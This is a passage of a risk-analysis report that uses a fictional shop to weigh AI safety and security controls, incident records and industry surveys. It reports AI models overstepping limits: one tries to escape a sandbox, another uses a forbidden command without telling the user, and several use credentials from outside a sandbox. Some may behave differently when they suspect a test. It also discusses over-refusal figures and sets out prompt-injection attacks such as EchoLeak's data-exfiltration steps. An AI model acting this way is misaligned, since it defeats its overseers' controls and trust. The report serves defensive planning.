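Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL, and their team included five of its ten designers. AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fixed in advance, which was the problem with the earlier tests of filters. The case for trusting CaMeL's result more than the filters' results is based on its design. A fraudster can keep rewording an email, but a rule in ordinary code that forbids payments to new accounts will still block the payment. He would have to find a mistake in the rules or a profitable action that they allow.

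*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents that pass messages to each other. In its example, an attacker plants instructions in a database, and one agent reads them and passes them to the agent in charge. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted at both stages, so the instructions don't change what either agent does. Fellside would need this if it gave the warehouse its own agent.

A limit protects only against the actions its designer anticipated. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office, and GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, according to Help Net Security. It cut an item's price to the machine's $0.50 minimum, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The minimum kept the attacker from getting any item for less than $0.50, but nothing stopped the vending agent from selling expensive goods at that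 price or changing another customer's order.

Limits in code should also help with accidents, although the evidence is thinner. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and earlier versions before release. In one case, a version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the network. It used a trick that had worked for another model elsewhere, but the request failed because this sandbox didn't have the flaw the trick relied on. In another case, the model's instructions prohibited fetching web pages with a particular command. The model reasoned that an exception was justified, used the command and didn't tell the user. Two incidents aren't an experiment, but they fit David C's advice to put limits in ordinary code outside the model.

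### Whether safety work brings security

The earliest relevant experiments suggested that safety and security share a weakness, so Fellside may not be able to pay for both through safety training alone. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on its own data. Hostile data weakened the model's safeguards, and harmless, commonly used data weakened them too, though less. The experiments used Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now very old, and the size of the effect may have changed.

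If Fellside retrained its agent on customer ratings, it could address both causes by repeating all its tests before putting the new version to work. It wouldn't have to know whether fraudsters had rigged the ratings or ordinary ratings had caused the damage.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside the limits set for it, and more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't claim that either improvement caused the other.

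Other comparisons suggest that one model can be much harder for outsiders to hijack than another without being better at staying within its limits. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5. Yet Anthropic found that Opus 5 got round restrictions to reach a user's goal about as often as Mythos 5 did, and ignored explicit constraints slightly more often.

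Refusing malicious users is another separate skill. In tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, even though it did well on injection tests. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which may partly explain its lower refusal rate.

Anthropic has directly tested whether its models overstep when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement on an AI safety hazard, but there is serious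 doubt about it because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier models to say it suspected a test, and it may behave differently when it has no such suspicion.

None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would give the safety training to only one of two copies of a model, then have the same adaptive attackers test both. Until a developer publishes a result like that, Fellside should not accept a good safety score as evidence that a model resists injection, or a good injection score as evidence that it is safe.

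### What security costs in usefulness

Security measures can make a model refuse honest people. At Fellside, for example, a customer's complaint about a "stolen" parcel might set off a fraud filter. Developers call this over-refusal, and it has increased in some recent models and decreased in others.

Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, while its wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 3.05% to 0.82%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was also the most resistant Haiku model yet to prompt injection. OpenAI found that training against GPT-Red did not change over-refusal. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably, but also refused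 more legitimate ones.

Filters have a more visible drawback, which is that they block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's cyber security filters will keep doing this, because the company wanted a wider margin while it improved them. The model's successor, Fable 5.2, blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were not needed for that level of protection.

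A security filter can make a system behave slightly worse. When the filters on Opus 5 block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly lower on some measures of good behaviour than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing damage. Testing Opus 5 alone would have missed this effect, so Fellside should test its agent with every filter switched on.

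### Which control reduces which risk

These experiments hardly cover conventional cyber risk. One exception is using a model to look for flaws in ordinary software so that a company can repair them. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence of how well it finds undiscovered flaws, and an attacker with similar tools can look for the same flaws.

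All of these tests measure how susceptible a system is once someone attacks it or a tester presents it with a temptation. Fellside would need records of real incidents to estimate how often such situations arise and how much damage they cause.

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the control works, or from a few cases. "Unknown" means there is no good basis for a guess.

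| Control | AI safety hazards | AI security threats | Conventional cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Unknown | Tested: fails against adaptive attack | Inferred: no effect |
| Training against attacks | Unknown | Tested: fixed examples fail; newer models resist a limited number of attempts | Inferred: no effect |
| Filters | Unknown | Tested: useful against simple attacks, weak against persistent ones | Inferred: little effect |
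| Limits on the agent, enforced by ordinary code | Inferred: smaller mistakes | Tested: CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks | Inferred: less for an intruder to misuse |
| Training the model to stay within its limits | Inferred: newer models overstep less, cause unclear | Unknown | Inferred: no effect |
| Repeating all tests after retraining | Inferred: catches accidental damage | Inferred: catches some poisoning | Inferred: no effect |
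| Human approval of large payments | Inferred: catches some mistakes | Inferred: catches some fraud | Inferred: catches some thefts |
| Stronger login | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: stops most use of stolen passwords |
| Searching software for flaws with a model | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: little effect | Tested: finds most known flaws |

No control in the table has a tested effect on more than one kind of risk. Tighter permissions ranked highest in the chain's budget because they reduced all three kinds of risk, but only their effect on prompt injection has experimental support. The manager could check part of the untested effects by replaying a few hundred of last year's mistaken refunds with the tighter permissions in place and counting how many would still have gone out.

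## Incident records: how often each kind of failure happens and what it costs

Fellside's manager can look for records of real failures in public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and researchers compile mostly from the news, and in technology companies' yearly studies of what data breaches cost. These records show fairly well what kinds of things go wrong, but they are a much less reliable guide to how likely each one is at a camping shop.

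### A decade of recorded incidents

In *SoK*, May, Krüger and Leich (2024) compared safety and security incidents from four public databases. They downloaded about 2,400 entries and dropped those that fell outside 2014 to 2023, no longer had their original reports available, described a concern rather than an event, or were unrelated to safety or security. This left 648 entries, or 442 after they removed duplicates, and they kept 240 after a closer reading.

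| | Safety | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, 2014–2023 | 132 | 62 | 46 |
| Incidents in 2022 | 26 | 11 | 8 |
| Incidents in 2023 | 19 | 26 | 11 |
| The AI misbehaved | 123 | 31 | 25 |
| Someone misused the AI | 9 | 31 | 21 |
| "Serious consequences" | 91 (69%) | 37 (60%) | 32 (70%) |
| A common case | Crash with driver assistance on | Misuse of a chatbot | Fraud with a faked voice or face |

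May and colleagues sorted the incidents by what was at risk, not by whether there was an adversary. They therefore count it as a security incident when a phone unlocks for its owner's lookalike, even if the lookalike picked it up by mistake.

The motor industry accounts for 76 of the 132 safety incidents, including 50 involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems and nine involving Cruise's self-driving cars. A company that neither makes nor runs vehicles should exclude those 76, which leaves 56 safety incidents against 62 security ones. Crashes are also unusually easy to count because they leave wreckage, a police report and often a story in the local paper. Regulators investigated 55 of the safety incidents.

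The table classes 69% of safety incidents and 60% of security incidents as serious, but the two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that safety incidents turn serious more often. A safety incident counts as serious if it caused a serious accident, and May and colleagues found deaths in 30 cases and injuries in 26. A security incident counts as serious if someone exploited the weakness, even if this caused no loss. In the remaining 25 security cases, someone noticed the weakness before an attacker used it.

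To compare the two kinds of incident fairly, we would need to know what share of exploited weaknesses hurt someone, but 38 of the 62 security entries don't specify any harm. The two kinds also enter the databases in different ways. A braking fault tends to make the news after a crash, while a researcher may publish a security flaw that has never hurt anyone.

In 2023, security incidents outnumbered safety incidents for the first time, by 26 to 19. May and colleagues connect this with the spread of generative AI, and ChatGPT features in 14 of the 62 security incidents. But the numbers are so small that the change could be due to chance. A fair coin tossed 45 times would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

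The rise in security incidents from 11 to 26 is harder to put down to chance, but part of it may come from a new source. One of the four databases, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists only security weaknesses, and all five of its entries that May and colleagues cite have 2023 in their reference numbers. The researchers also downloaded the data on 2 January 2024, before late reports of 2023 incidents could arrive.

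### Newer counts

The AI Incident Database, one of the four that May and colleagues used, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined the causes of 200 of them, chosen at random. AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased results, contributed to 89, far more than any other cause.

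By contrast, she reports that most of the attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments and did no real damage. Researchers showed, for instance, that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer towards oncoming traffic. In ordinary use, the typical attack was a jailbreak.

Hoffmann also distinguishes two kinds of accident that a company could miss if it looked only for faulty answers. One is a system that works but is used in the wrong place. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire, and officers responded to the alerts about 70 times a day, which made the police slower to answer emergency calls.

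The other is human review that doesn't work. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English exam for somebody else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate high enough to be suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree to invalidate a result, yet they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government cancelled visas on that basis. Fellside's rule that a second person must approve large refunds could fail in the same way. If the approver agrees with the agent 500 times in a row, the manager should check whether the approver is reading the emails.

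The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers the same database but uses a language model to classify every incident. The tracker classifies about half of them as intentional, and the largest category is malicious actors, mainly people committing fraud. The intentional share has risen every year since 2021, while the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen.

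Hoffmann, by contrast, concludes that most incidents are unintentional. The two projects used the same database but different samples and categories, which may explain why their findings differ. Hoffmann couldn't tell in 48 of her 200 cases whether someone had misused an ordinary tool or built one to do harm. The MIT team says its classifier agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but still calls the trends only indicative.

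Neither figure measures how often people attack AI systems. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents in the MIT tracker. If a caller cloned the voice of Fellside's director and asked the accounts department for an urgent transfer, the attack would be deliberate and depend on AI, but it would exploit a person's trust in a familiar voice. It belongs under conventional cyber risk, and the remedy is to ring the director back. A rise in such calls is not evidence that more people are attacking AI systems by hiding instructions in emails.

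### Air Canada and EchoLeak

Two well-documented cases show how poorly a recorded cost can reflect the size of a problem.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

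In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. He found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so one of the best-known AI accidents may not have involved a modern language model. The ruling still matters to Fellside, because a court could hold the shop to whatever its agent promises.

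EchoLeak was an AI security threat. Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, disclosed it in June 2025 after finding it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An attack would have gone like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. It contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee, so that Microsoft's injection filter lets them through.
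2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the mailbox for relevant material and picks up the attacker's email along with genuine documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot takes something confidential from those documents and writes it into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the confidential text to the attacker.

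The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customer had been affected.

EchoLeak's recorded cost to customers is zero, while the Air Canada chatbot's error cost C$812. These figures are a poor basis for setting priorities. People usually record an accident only after it happens, so the entry includes an actual loss. A security flaw may be recorded only because a researcher found it before an attacker did, and the loss an attack would have caused is unknown.

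### From a count to a likelihood

Farlow and Tania Sadhani, a machine-learning researcher, ran the AI Security Likelihood Project to supply the missing probabilities. The project received a $50,000 grant from the Foresight Institute, according to MINT Lab's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*. Farlow and Sadhani searched incident databases, found 91 AI security incidents and added details to each. In *MINT Seminar Dec 5*, Stone describes a plan to combine real-world data with Bayesian modelling to help organisations decide which controls to prioritise.

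Farlow and Sadhani announced the final report in *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*, but neither that announcement nor the abstracts of their talks give a yearly rate or a margin of error. The count of 91 incidents can't be used as a yearly rate.

In a simple version, a company writes down what it believes before looking at any records, as if it had already seen *a* events in *b* years. It then observes *k* events in *n* years. The new estimate of the yearly rate is

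(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose Fellside starts by assuming one successful injection every two years, so a is 1 and b is 2. Its records show one fraud in one year, which raises the estimate to 2/3, or 0.67 a year. This estimate is very rough because, on these assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.12 and 1.6 a year. If Fellside and nine similar shops pool their records and find three frauds in ten shop-years, the estimate falls to 4/12, or 0.33 a year, and the 90% range narrows to between 0.11 and 0.65.

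The pooled records help because they include shops that suffered no fraud. A public database gives the number of incidents but not the number of organisations that could have had one, because nobody reports a year in which nothing happened. If the 91 incidents came from 100,000 organisations over one year, the chance for each was about one in 1,100, but if they came from ten million, it was about one in 110,000.

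The formula also assumes a steady rate, which suits muddled emails better than the white text, because attackers change their behaviour. *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*, the notice for a later talk by Sadhani, describes the project as a test of whether existing cyber risk models could be extended to AI. Those models have the same problem, but there are many more past attacks to base them on.

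### What breaches cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is one of the main sources on cost. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and interviewed more than 3,550 of their security staff and executives. IBM, which sponsored and analysed the study, sells security products and advice, so it benefits when readers find the results alarming.

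| Kind of breach | How common in the sample | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach | Every organisation had one | $4.99m |
| Attackers used AI | One in four malicious breaches | $6m |
| Attackers targeted AI models or applications | More than 20% of organisations | $6m for model inversion |

Only the bottom row is about attacks on AI. The middle row, from a press release by IBM (2026), mostly covers AI-written malicious software and faked voices and faces, much like the call to Fellside's accounts department. Model inversion means working out a model's training data from its answers. The table has no average for every kind of attack on AI, and a prompt injection that costs a shop £180 is hardly comparable with one that exposes a hospital's patient records.

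AI seems to raise the cost of a breach, but other factors matter far more. Breaches in which attackers used AI cost about $1m more than average. The average US breach cost about $11.5m, more than double the global average.

In the previous year's study, 13% of 600 organisations had AI-related breaches, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. A rise to over 20% is too large to be chance if the two samples are comparable. But more companies now run AI systems, which would produce more breaches even if no system had become easier to attack.

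Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so neither percentage is a company's chance of having one. To estimate its expected annual loss, Fellside needs to know how often incidents happen and how much they cost. IBM's study covers only the cost, and only for data breaches, while most of Fellside's losses are refunds.

The same gap undermines the study's most quoted advice. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems, but there is no matching figure for organisations without a breach. The controls would look very valuable if 40% of those organisations lacked them, but the 92% figure would be almost no evidence for them if 90% did. There are other good reasons to restrict access, and David C's advice to limit what an agent's tools can do doesn't depend on IBM's percentage.

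IBM also found that breaches cost $1.93m less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work. The tools may have reduced the cost, or companies that can afford them may also have more staff and better backups. IBM sells such tools, which is a reason to want a study that separates the two explanations.

Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes another yearly breach report. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) say they worked with Verizon to include some of their results in its 2026 edition. Their analysis for Anthropic, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, covers attackers who use AI. It could help Fellside's security team prepare for more convincing phishing emails, but it doesn't show how often anyone hijacks an agent.

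### Missing reports and mixed categories

Most entries in the AI Incident Database start with a news report, and Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. Fellside's agent misreads 400 emails a year, but no newspaper would report those mistakes. The problem would be missing from the public record even if every online shop had it.

The timing of entries is uneven too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes about 100 new entries from August to October 2025, some about older events that had only just come to light. A high count in one quarter may therefore reflect the volunteers' backlog more than a change in how often AI fails.

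May and colleagues note that reports often leave out the harm for legal reasons, and they suspect that some firms withhold details to avoid losing money. Attacks probably go unreported more often than crashes, because a company that loses customer data to an injection can sometimes describe it as a "technical issue", while a car crash is harder to hide. Nobody knows how many attacks go unreported, so the count can't be reliably adjusted to include them.

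Accidents can also stay hidden, sometimes from the people responsible. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate hours of home care to disabled people. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. People complained for a long time, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. An AI agent that wrongly refuses refunds could be just as hard to spot.

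The Likelihood Project found 91 AI security incidents, while *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a later online index, has more than 7,000 entries under a similar label. The compilers must be counting different things, because attacks can't have become 77 times more common between the two counts.

Vulnerabilities are also easy to confuse with incidents. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security vendor TrendAI, counts 6,086 published vulnerabilities that affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025, about 1.8% of all the vulnerabilities it examined. The figure is a reasonable guide to how much patching a security team will have to do, but a poor guide to how often it will suffer a break-in, because many vulnerabilities never lead to an attack.

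Regulation may not fix this soon. *Position* (2024), a paper on disclosing AI flaws, points out that under the EU's AI Act, companies report incidents by their harm and impact and don't have to give details of a security cause. If Fellside's agent sent out customers' addresses, Fellside could report the leak without saying whether an attacker had asked for them. Most voluntary reporting schemes don't focus on security either.

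### A partial ranking

Comparisons within one source are more reliable than comparisons between sources, because the same people counted by the same rules. The records support two rankings based on comparisons within a single source.

AI accidents are more common than attacks on AI. AI failures contributed to 89 of Hoffmann's 200 incidents, and most of the attacks in the database were experiments. Bias in press coverage would have to be very strong to reverse this order, and journalists like to report attacks such as chatbot hacks.

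Conventional breaches are also more common than attacks on AI. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's sample reported a breach that targeted AI, so up to 80% had only conventional breaches. Phishing was still the most common entry point, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because many of the breaches that targeted AI may have begun with a stolen password or a missing access control, which are conventional weaknesses.

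These records don't settle whether accidents or ordinary break-ins should come first. The incident databases hardly cover conventional attacks, IBM's study of breaches leaves out most AI accidents, and a death in a car can't be compared with a $4.99m breach without putting a monetary value on a life. Fellside has to use its own register to decide, and in that register the range for misread emails overlaps with the range for the password.

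Attacks on AI rank third by number of recorded losses, but that ranking is the least certain of the three. Companies have the most reason to hide these attacks, IBM's figures suggest that they are becoming more common, and a flaw like EchoLeak could have exposed confidential documents at many companies at once. Fellside could reasonably spend most of this year's money on the emails and the password, and still stop the agent from opening every customer's record. It should also start logging how many emails the agent reads and how many contain hidden instructions, including instructions that fail. After a year, the manager could work out what share of her own shop's emails contain them.

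## Surveys: how organisations rank, fund and assign the work

Fellside's manager has to set a budget before she has a full year of logs, so she may want to know what other organisations do about attacks on AI. Surveys can give her a fair idea of who does the work and which tools they use. Surveys are much weaker evidence of whether any of it reduces losses, because nearly all the answers come from security staff describing their own departments.

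### Two early surveys and a newer study

In 2020, few organisations had anyone working on AI security. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 organisations said AI security was important to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

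Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Some that rented their models expected the supplier to deal with security, and Fellside could easily make the same assumption. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most damage, data poisoning came first with ten votes. The list didn't include prompt injection, so the ranking is no longer a useful guide.

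Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, anonymously surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone had bypassed one of their AI systems. When asked what had happened, only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as thieves using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify. Even if all nine had suffered attacks on machine learning, the share would be about 10% of the sample.

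Two of the five cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. The clearest attack came from inside the supply chain. Workers who labelled training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

The questionnaire also tested how reliable respondents' stated concerns were. Alongside the real attacks, Grosse and colleagues included an invented one in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it. When asked about security challenges before any attacks were named, respondents mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times.

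Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a newer but much smaller study published in February 2026. They recruited some of the participants at a 2023 conference, so some of the opinions may be three years old. Professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference.

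That contrast is less certain than it sounds. The probability of seeing so strong a link by chance was 1.7% for security education and 3.5% for security work experience, compared with 10.1% and 5.6% for the same measures of a machine-learning background. Researchers usually accept a link when this probability is below 5%, but with only 12 people, one different answer could have moved the 5.6% below that threshold. Kakkad and colleagues treat much of their evidence as exploratory.

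The academic half of the study involved 15 students, who did a different exercise, so their results can't be compared directly with the professionals'. The students tried to poison a fictional bakery's chatbot until it mistook one kind of cookie for something else. Afterwards, more of them rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. Most already had a background in information security. Still, an afternoon spent trying to fool the refund agent might be an easy way to interest Fellside's product manager in the white text.

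### How companies protect their AI now

By 2026, most security teams had at least begun to deal with AI. Security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed over 300 security professionals for their AI Security Decisions Report. Respondents most often secured AI with their existing general-purpose tools and processes, followed by features built in by AI and cloud suppliers, then controls built in-house, and lastly specialised AI security products (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*).

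The survey also asked which AI assets had a dedicated control, meaning one set up for that asset in particular. Three assets that agents depend on were the least likely to have one:

- the orchestration layer, which at Fellside is the software connecting the model to the inbox, the customer records and the refund system
- runtime data, such as the emails and records the agent reads while it works
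- the agent's identity, meaning the account and credentials it uses to issue refunds

When Zeltser and Yu asked respondents what worried them most, the most common answers were runtime data and agent identities, two of the assets least likely to have dedicated controls. Respondents worried least about code written by AI, which was the most common AI asset. Fewer than half of the organisations that had such code had a dedicated control for it.

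An asset can be protected without a dedicated control. If Fellside's database refuses any request for more than one customer's record, that rule limits the agent even though it applies to everyone. A respondent could reasonably describe the rule as an existing tool. But the survey doesn't measure whether existing tools work, so a company with strict database rules could give the same answer as one that relies on antivirus software, which is unlikely to detect a prompt injection.

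The survey also probably drew people who had thought about AI security more than most. Zeltser invited readers to take it while introducing the AI Defense Matrix, a framework he and Yu had designed, and said the answers would shape its next version. The gaps in an average company may therefore be wider than the survey suggests.

### Who is accountable

In the same survey, fewer than half of the organisations made the chief information security officer or central security leadership primarily accountable for AI security decisions. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the job with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. Zeltser reports that respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable security chief to report no dedicated control for any AI asset.

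A survey by the security vendor Check Point had similar results. TechInformed reports that 44% of organisations held the security chief or the security team primarily accountable for the risk, 40% a committee drawn from several departments and 36% the heads of IT. These add up to 120%, so some organisations must have named more than one. Only 14% actively enforced and audited their AI security policies, although 45% had written them down.

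Security teams can also end up answering for decisions they had little say in. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes this happening at companies that introduced generative AI before they had policies or controls for it. At Fellside, the product manager chose an agent that reads strangers' emails and pays refunds. If the security team now takes over the white-text risk, it needs the authority to restrict those refunds.

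IANS, a research and advisory firm, and the recruiters Artico Search surveyed 113 security chiefs in April and May 2026. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their present AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8. IANS (2026) also compared chiefs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic:

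| Security chief's answer | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance has a clearly defined owner | 74% | 40% |
| The security chief owns the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Senior leaders understand AI risk fairly well or better | 80% | 48% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |

The table compares levels of confidence, and nobody checked whether the optimists had fewer incidents, so it doesn't show that Fellside would be safer if it named an owner and gave the security team the budget. The link could also run the other way or have a third cause. A chief may feel pessimistic because another department took the budget. Or a board that takes AI seriously may appoint an owner, fund the work and buy better controls at the same time, and the appointment itself might have done very little.

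The link between maturity and lower risk has a similar weakness, since the same person supplied both answers. A chief who thinks highly of the programme will probably also think the remaining risk is low. That confidence might be justified, but IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% of organisations hadn't tested the security of their AI systems, although 66% had a dedicated AI policy. The chain's AI security team would also have reported low risk if it had installed the filter and tried it only on the fixed test.

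IANS also claims that stronger technical controls don't distinguish the optimists from the pessimists, citing a gap of only 12 percentage points in programme maturity. With 113 people split into two groups, chance could easily explain that gap or hide a larger one. The finding isn't a good reason for Fellside to put off the warehouse check. The better reason to name an owner is still that neither team is responsible for the agent's tendency to accept what customers tell it.

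### Where new money goes

A second IANS survey, of 500 security executives in the United States, covered their budgets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 69% named AI as a priority for new spending, more than any other area. But median budget growth was zero, and 55% of respondents kept their budgets flat or cut them. At many companies, any increase in AI spending therefore probably came out of the rest of the security budget.

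Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports that overall security spending is up 5%, which looks like a different result from the same survey. Both results can be true if the 5% is an average. For example, if six out of ten companies keep their budgets flat and the other four raise theirs by 12.5%, the average increase is 5% but the median is zero. IANS also seems to have used the average before. Hildreth (2025), in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*, gives average growth of 4% for 2025, down from 8% the year before.

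A bigger problem is that "AI" spending in these answers can include more than protecting AI. Jones lists automated security operations and better identity and access management as two areas of AI-related spending. The first uses AI to defend the company and wouldn't stop white text in an email. The second could help with both stolen logins and agents' accounts, depending on what the company buys. Fellside therefore can't tell from the 69% how many companies are spending more to protect their AI from attack.

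Fellside's industry has a separate benchmark, based on over 200 security chiefs, from RH-ISAC, an industry body for retail and hospitality. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* lists AI as their top concern, at 71%. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending in the same benchmark rose from 0.57% of revenue to 0.75% during 2025. For a shop with £10m in sales, that would be a rise from £57,000 to £75,000 a year.

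The figure would make a poor target for Fellside, partly because the benchmark describes large organisations. It also covers only security spending, so it would exclude any tests on muddled emails that the product manager pays for out of her own budget. A company could double its spending on AI accidents without changing its position in any of these budget surveys. The surveys can show how money moves between security projects, but they leave out much of the choice that Fellside's manager faces.

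### What a panel of experts would do first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts to identify what deserves attention across the whole field of AI security, rather than asking companies what they do. The team came mainly from RAND and from Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems.

It began with 60 possible projects, gathered with the help of five early interviews. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society met at a workshop, where they added ideas and scored the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had used when scoring. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the team counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. The final calculation was

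cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If nine groups are already working on a project, the formula divides its value by ten, on the assumption that a new group would contribute an equal share. The ranking by cost-effectiveness turned out very different from the ranking by importance, as these eight of the 68 projects show:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
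|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-level red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Advice on responding to AI incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
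| Public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy had the highest importance score, and the public hub had the highest cost-effectiveness score. Audit protocols scored well on both.

A few changed ratings could alter the order of the importance list. A 5 counts for 100 and a 4 for only 10, so if one of the 14 experts changes a 4 to a 5, the project's average rises by 6.4 points. Fewer than 12 points separate the first project from the tenth, so two experts making that change could have reversed them. The experts also disagreed more than usual about the deterrence strategy and less than usual about permission frameworks, which arguably makes permission frameworks the firmer recommendation.

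Fellside can decide what its agent has permission to do, even though it can't run a national deterrence strategy. Permission frameworks got a very low cost-effectiveness score, but that score is about whether another group should start developing them, so it shouldn't discourage Fellside from using them. Research funders have good reason to avoid a crowded subject, but a shop looking for a method to borrow benefits if ten groups have already worked on it. Fellside also needs far less than a general framework, since a few rules in its own database and payment software would cover the refunds.

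Some of the research team stood to gain from the results. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, two as co-founders with shares in it. Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, both of which did well on cost-effectiveness, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another team member co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents.

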